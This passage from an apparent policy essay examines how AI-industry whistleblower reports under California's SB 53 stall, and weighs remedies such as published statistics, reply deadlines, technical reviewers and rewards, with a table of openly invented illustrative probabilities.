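The critics' argument fits the two OpenAI employees better. They had a specific complaint and the executives' written replies. The Times published their story on 29 September, and a congressional letter mentioned it a month later. A story in the spring, before anyone had heard of the attack, might have had less effect, but it could have pressured OpenAI while there was still time to improve the monitoring.

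An insider can also report to an agency first and go public if nothing happens. SB 53 does not explicitly protect the second step. The AI Whistleblower Initiative criticised California's expert advisory group for not recommending a right to go public about imminent threats.

### Proposed remedies

**Published statistics** would show where reports stall, although they wouldn't move any report forward. California's yearly summary could list how many reports were received, how many were assessed and confirmed, how many led to a demand for documents or a change by the company, and how long each step took. It would also show successes without naming anyone. But if the state received only three reports in a year, a developer might guess the source, so officials might have to group small numbers or publish them late.

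The AI Whistleblower Initiative notes that California's expert group did not call for reply deadlines. Deadlines would improve triage by preventing reports from lying unread, but an agency can meet them by refusing quickly. The SEC's New York office rejected Markopolos's second warning about Madoff in about a day. For a deadline to be useful, officials would therefore also have to give reasons and let the person who made the report answer them.

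If a technical expert received the reports, regulators would be able to assess their technical claims, and more insiders might be willing to write. California's attorney general is hiring an AI expert, which is a start. One person could recognise a serious report but would struggle to rerun a test or search a developer's logs, and would need help from outside evaluators. Protecting those evaluators when they report concerns themselves would give officials another source of expert warnings, although developers might respond by showing evaluators less.

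**Rewards** would bring in more reports. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that few workers can afford to come forward unless they can recover what they lose. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay after a report, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

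A share of a fine is a poor reward for preventing harm, because there may be no fine if an agency persuades a company to fix a model before release. The rewards would also be small under SB 53. The SEC pays at most 30% of what it collects, and the same share of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000 per violation, which a senior AI researcher may earn in less than a year. A fixed payment for any confirmed report that leads to a correction would suit early warnings better, and a larger penalty for retaliation would reduce what insiders lose by reporting.

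The invented figures from the start give a rough idea of how much these changes could achieve. The table is based on the generous assumption that a reward produces a second, independent report.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Chance of at least one order |
|---|---|---|
| None | One report | 11% |
| Published statistics | No direct effect | 11% |
| Reply deadline | Triage rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 15% |
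| Technical recipient | Technical assessment rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 17% |
| Reward | Two reports instead of one | 21% |
| Deadline, technical recipient and reward | All of the above | 39% |

Most warnings in this example would fail even with all the remedies, because no remedy improves the collection of evidence or gives officials a new power to issue an order. Ganz and Koch suggest one change that could help with both. They write that the Office of Emergency Services can specify in detail what developers must assess and report about their models. If it required them to report every test that gave a dangerous result, a company that left one out could be breaking the law. The attorney general would then have a legal violation to act on, which he now lacks in such cases, and an insider would only have to tell him which test was missing.
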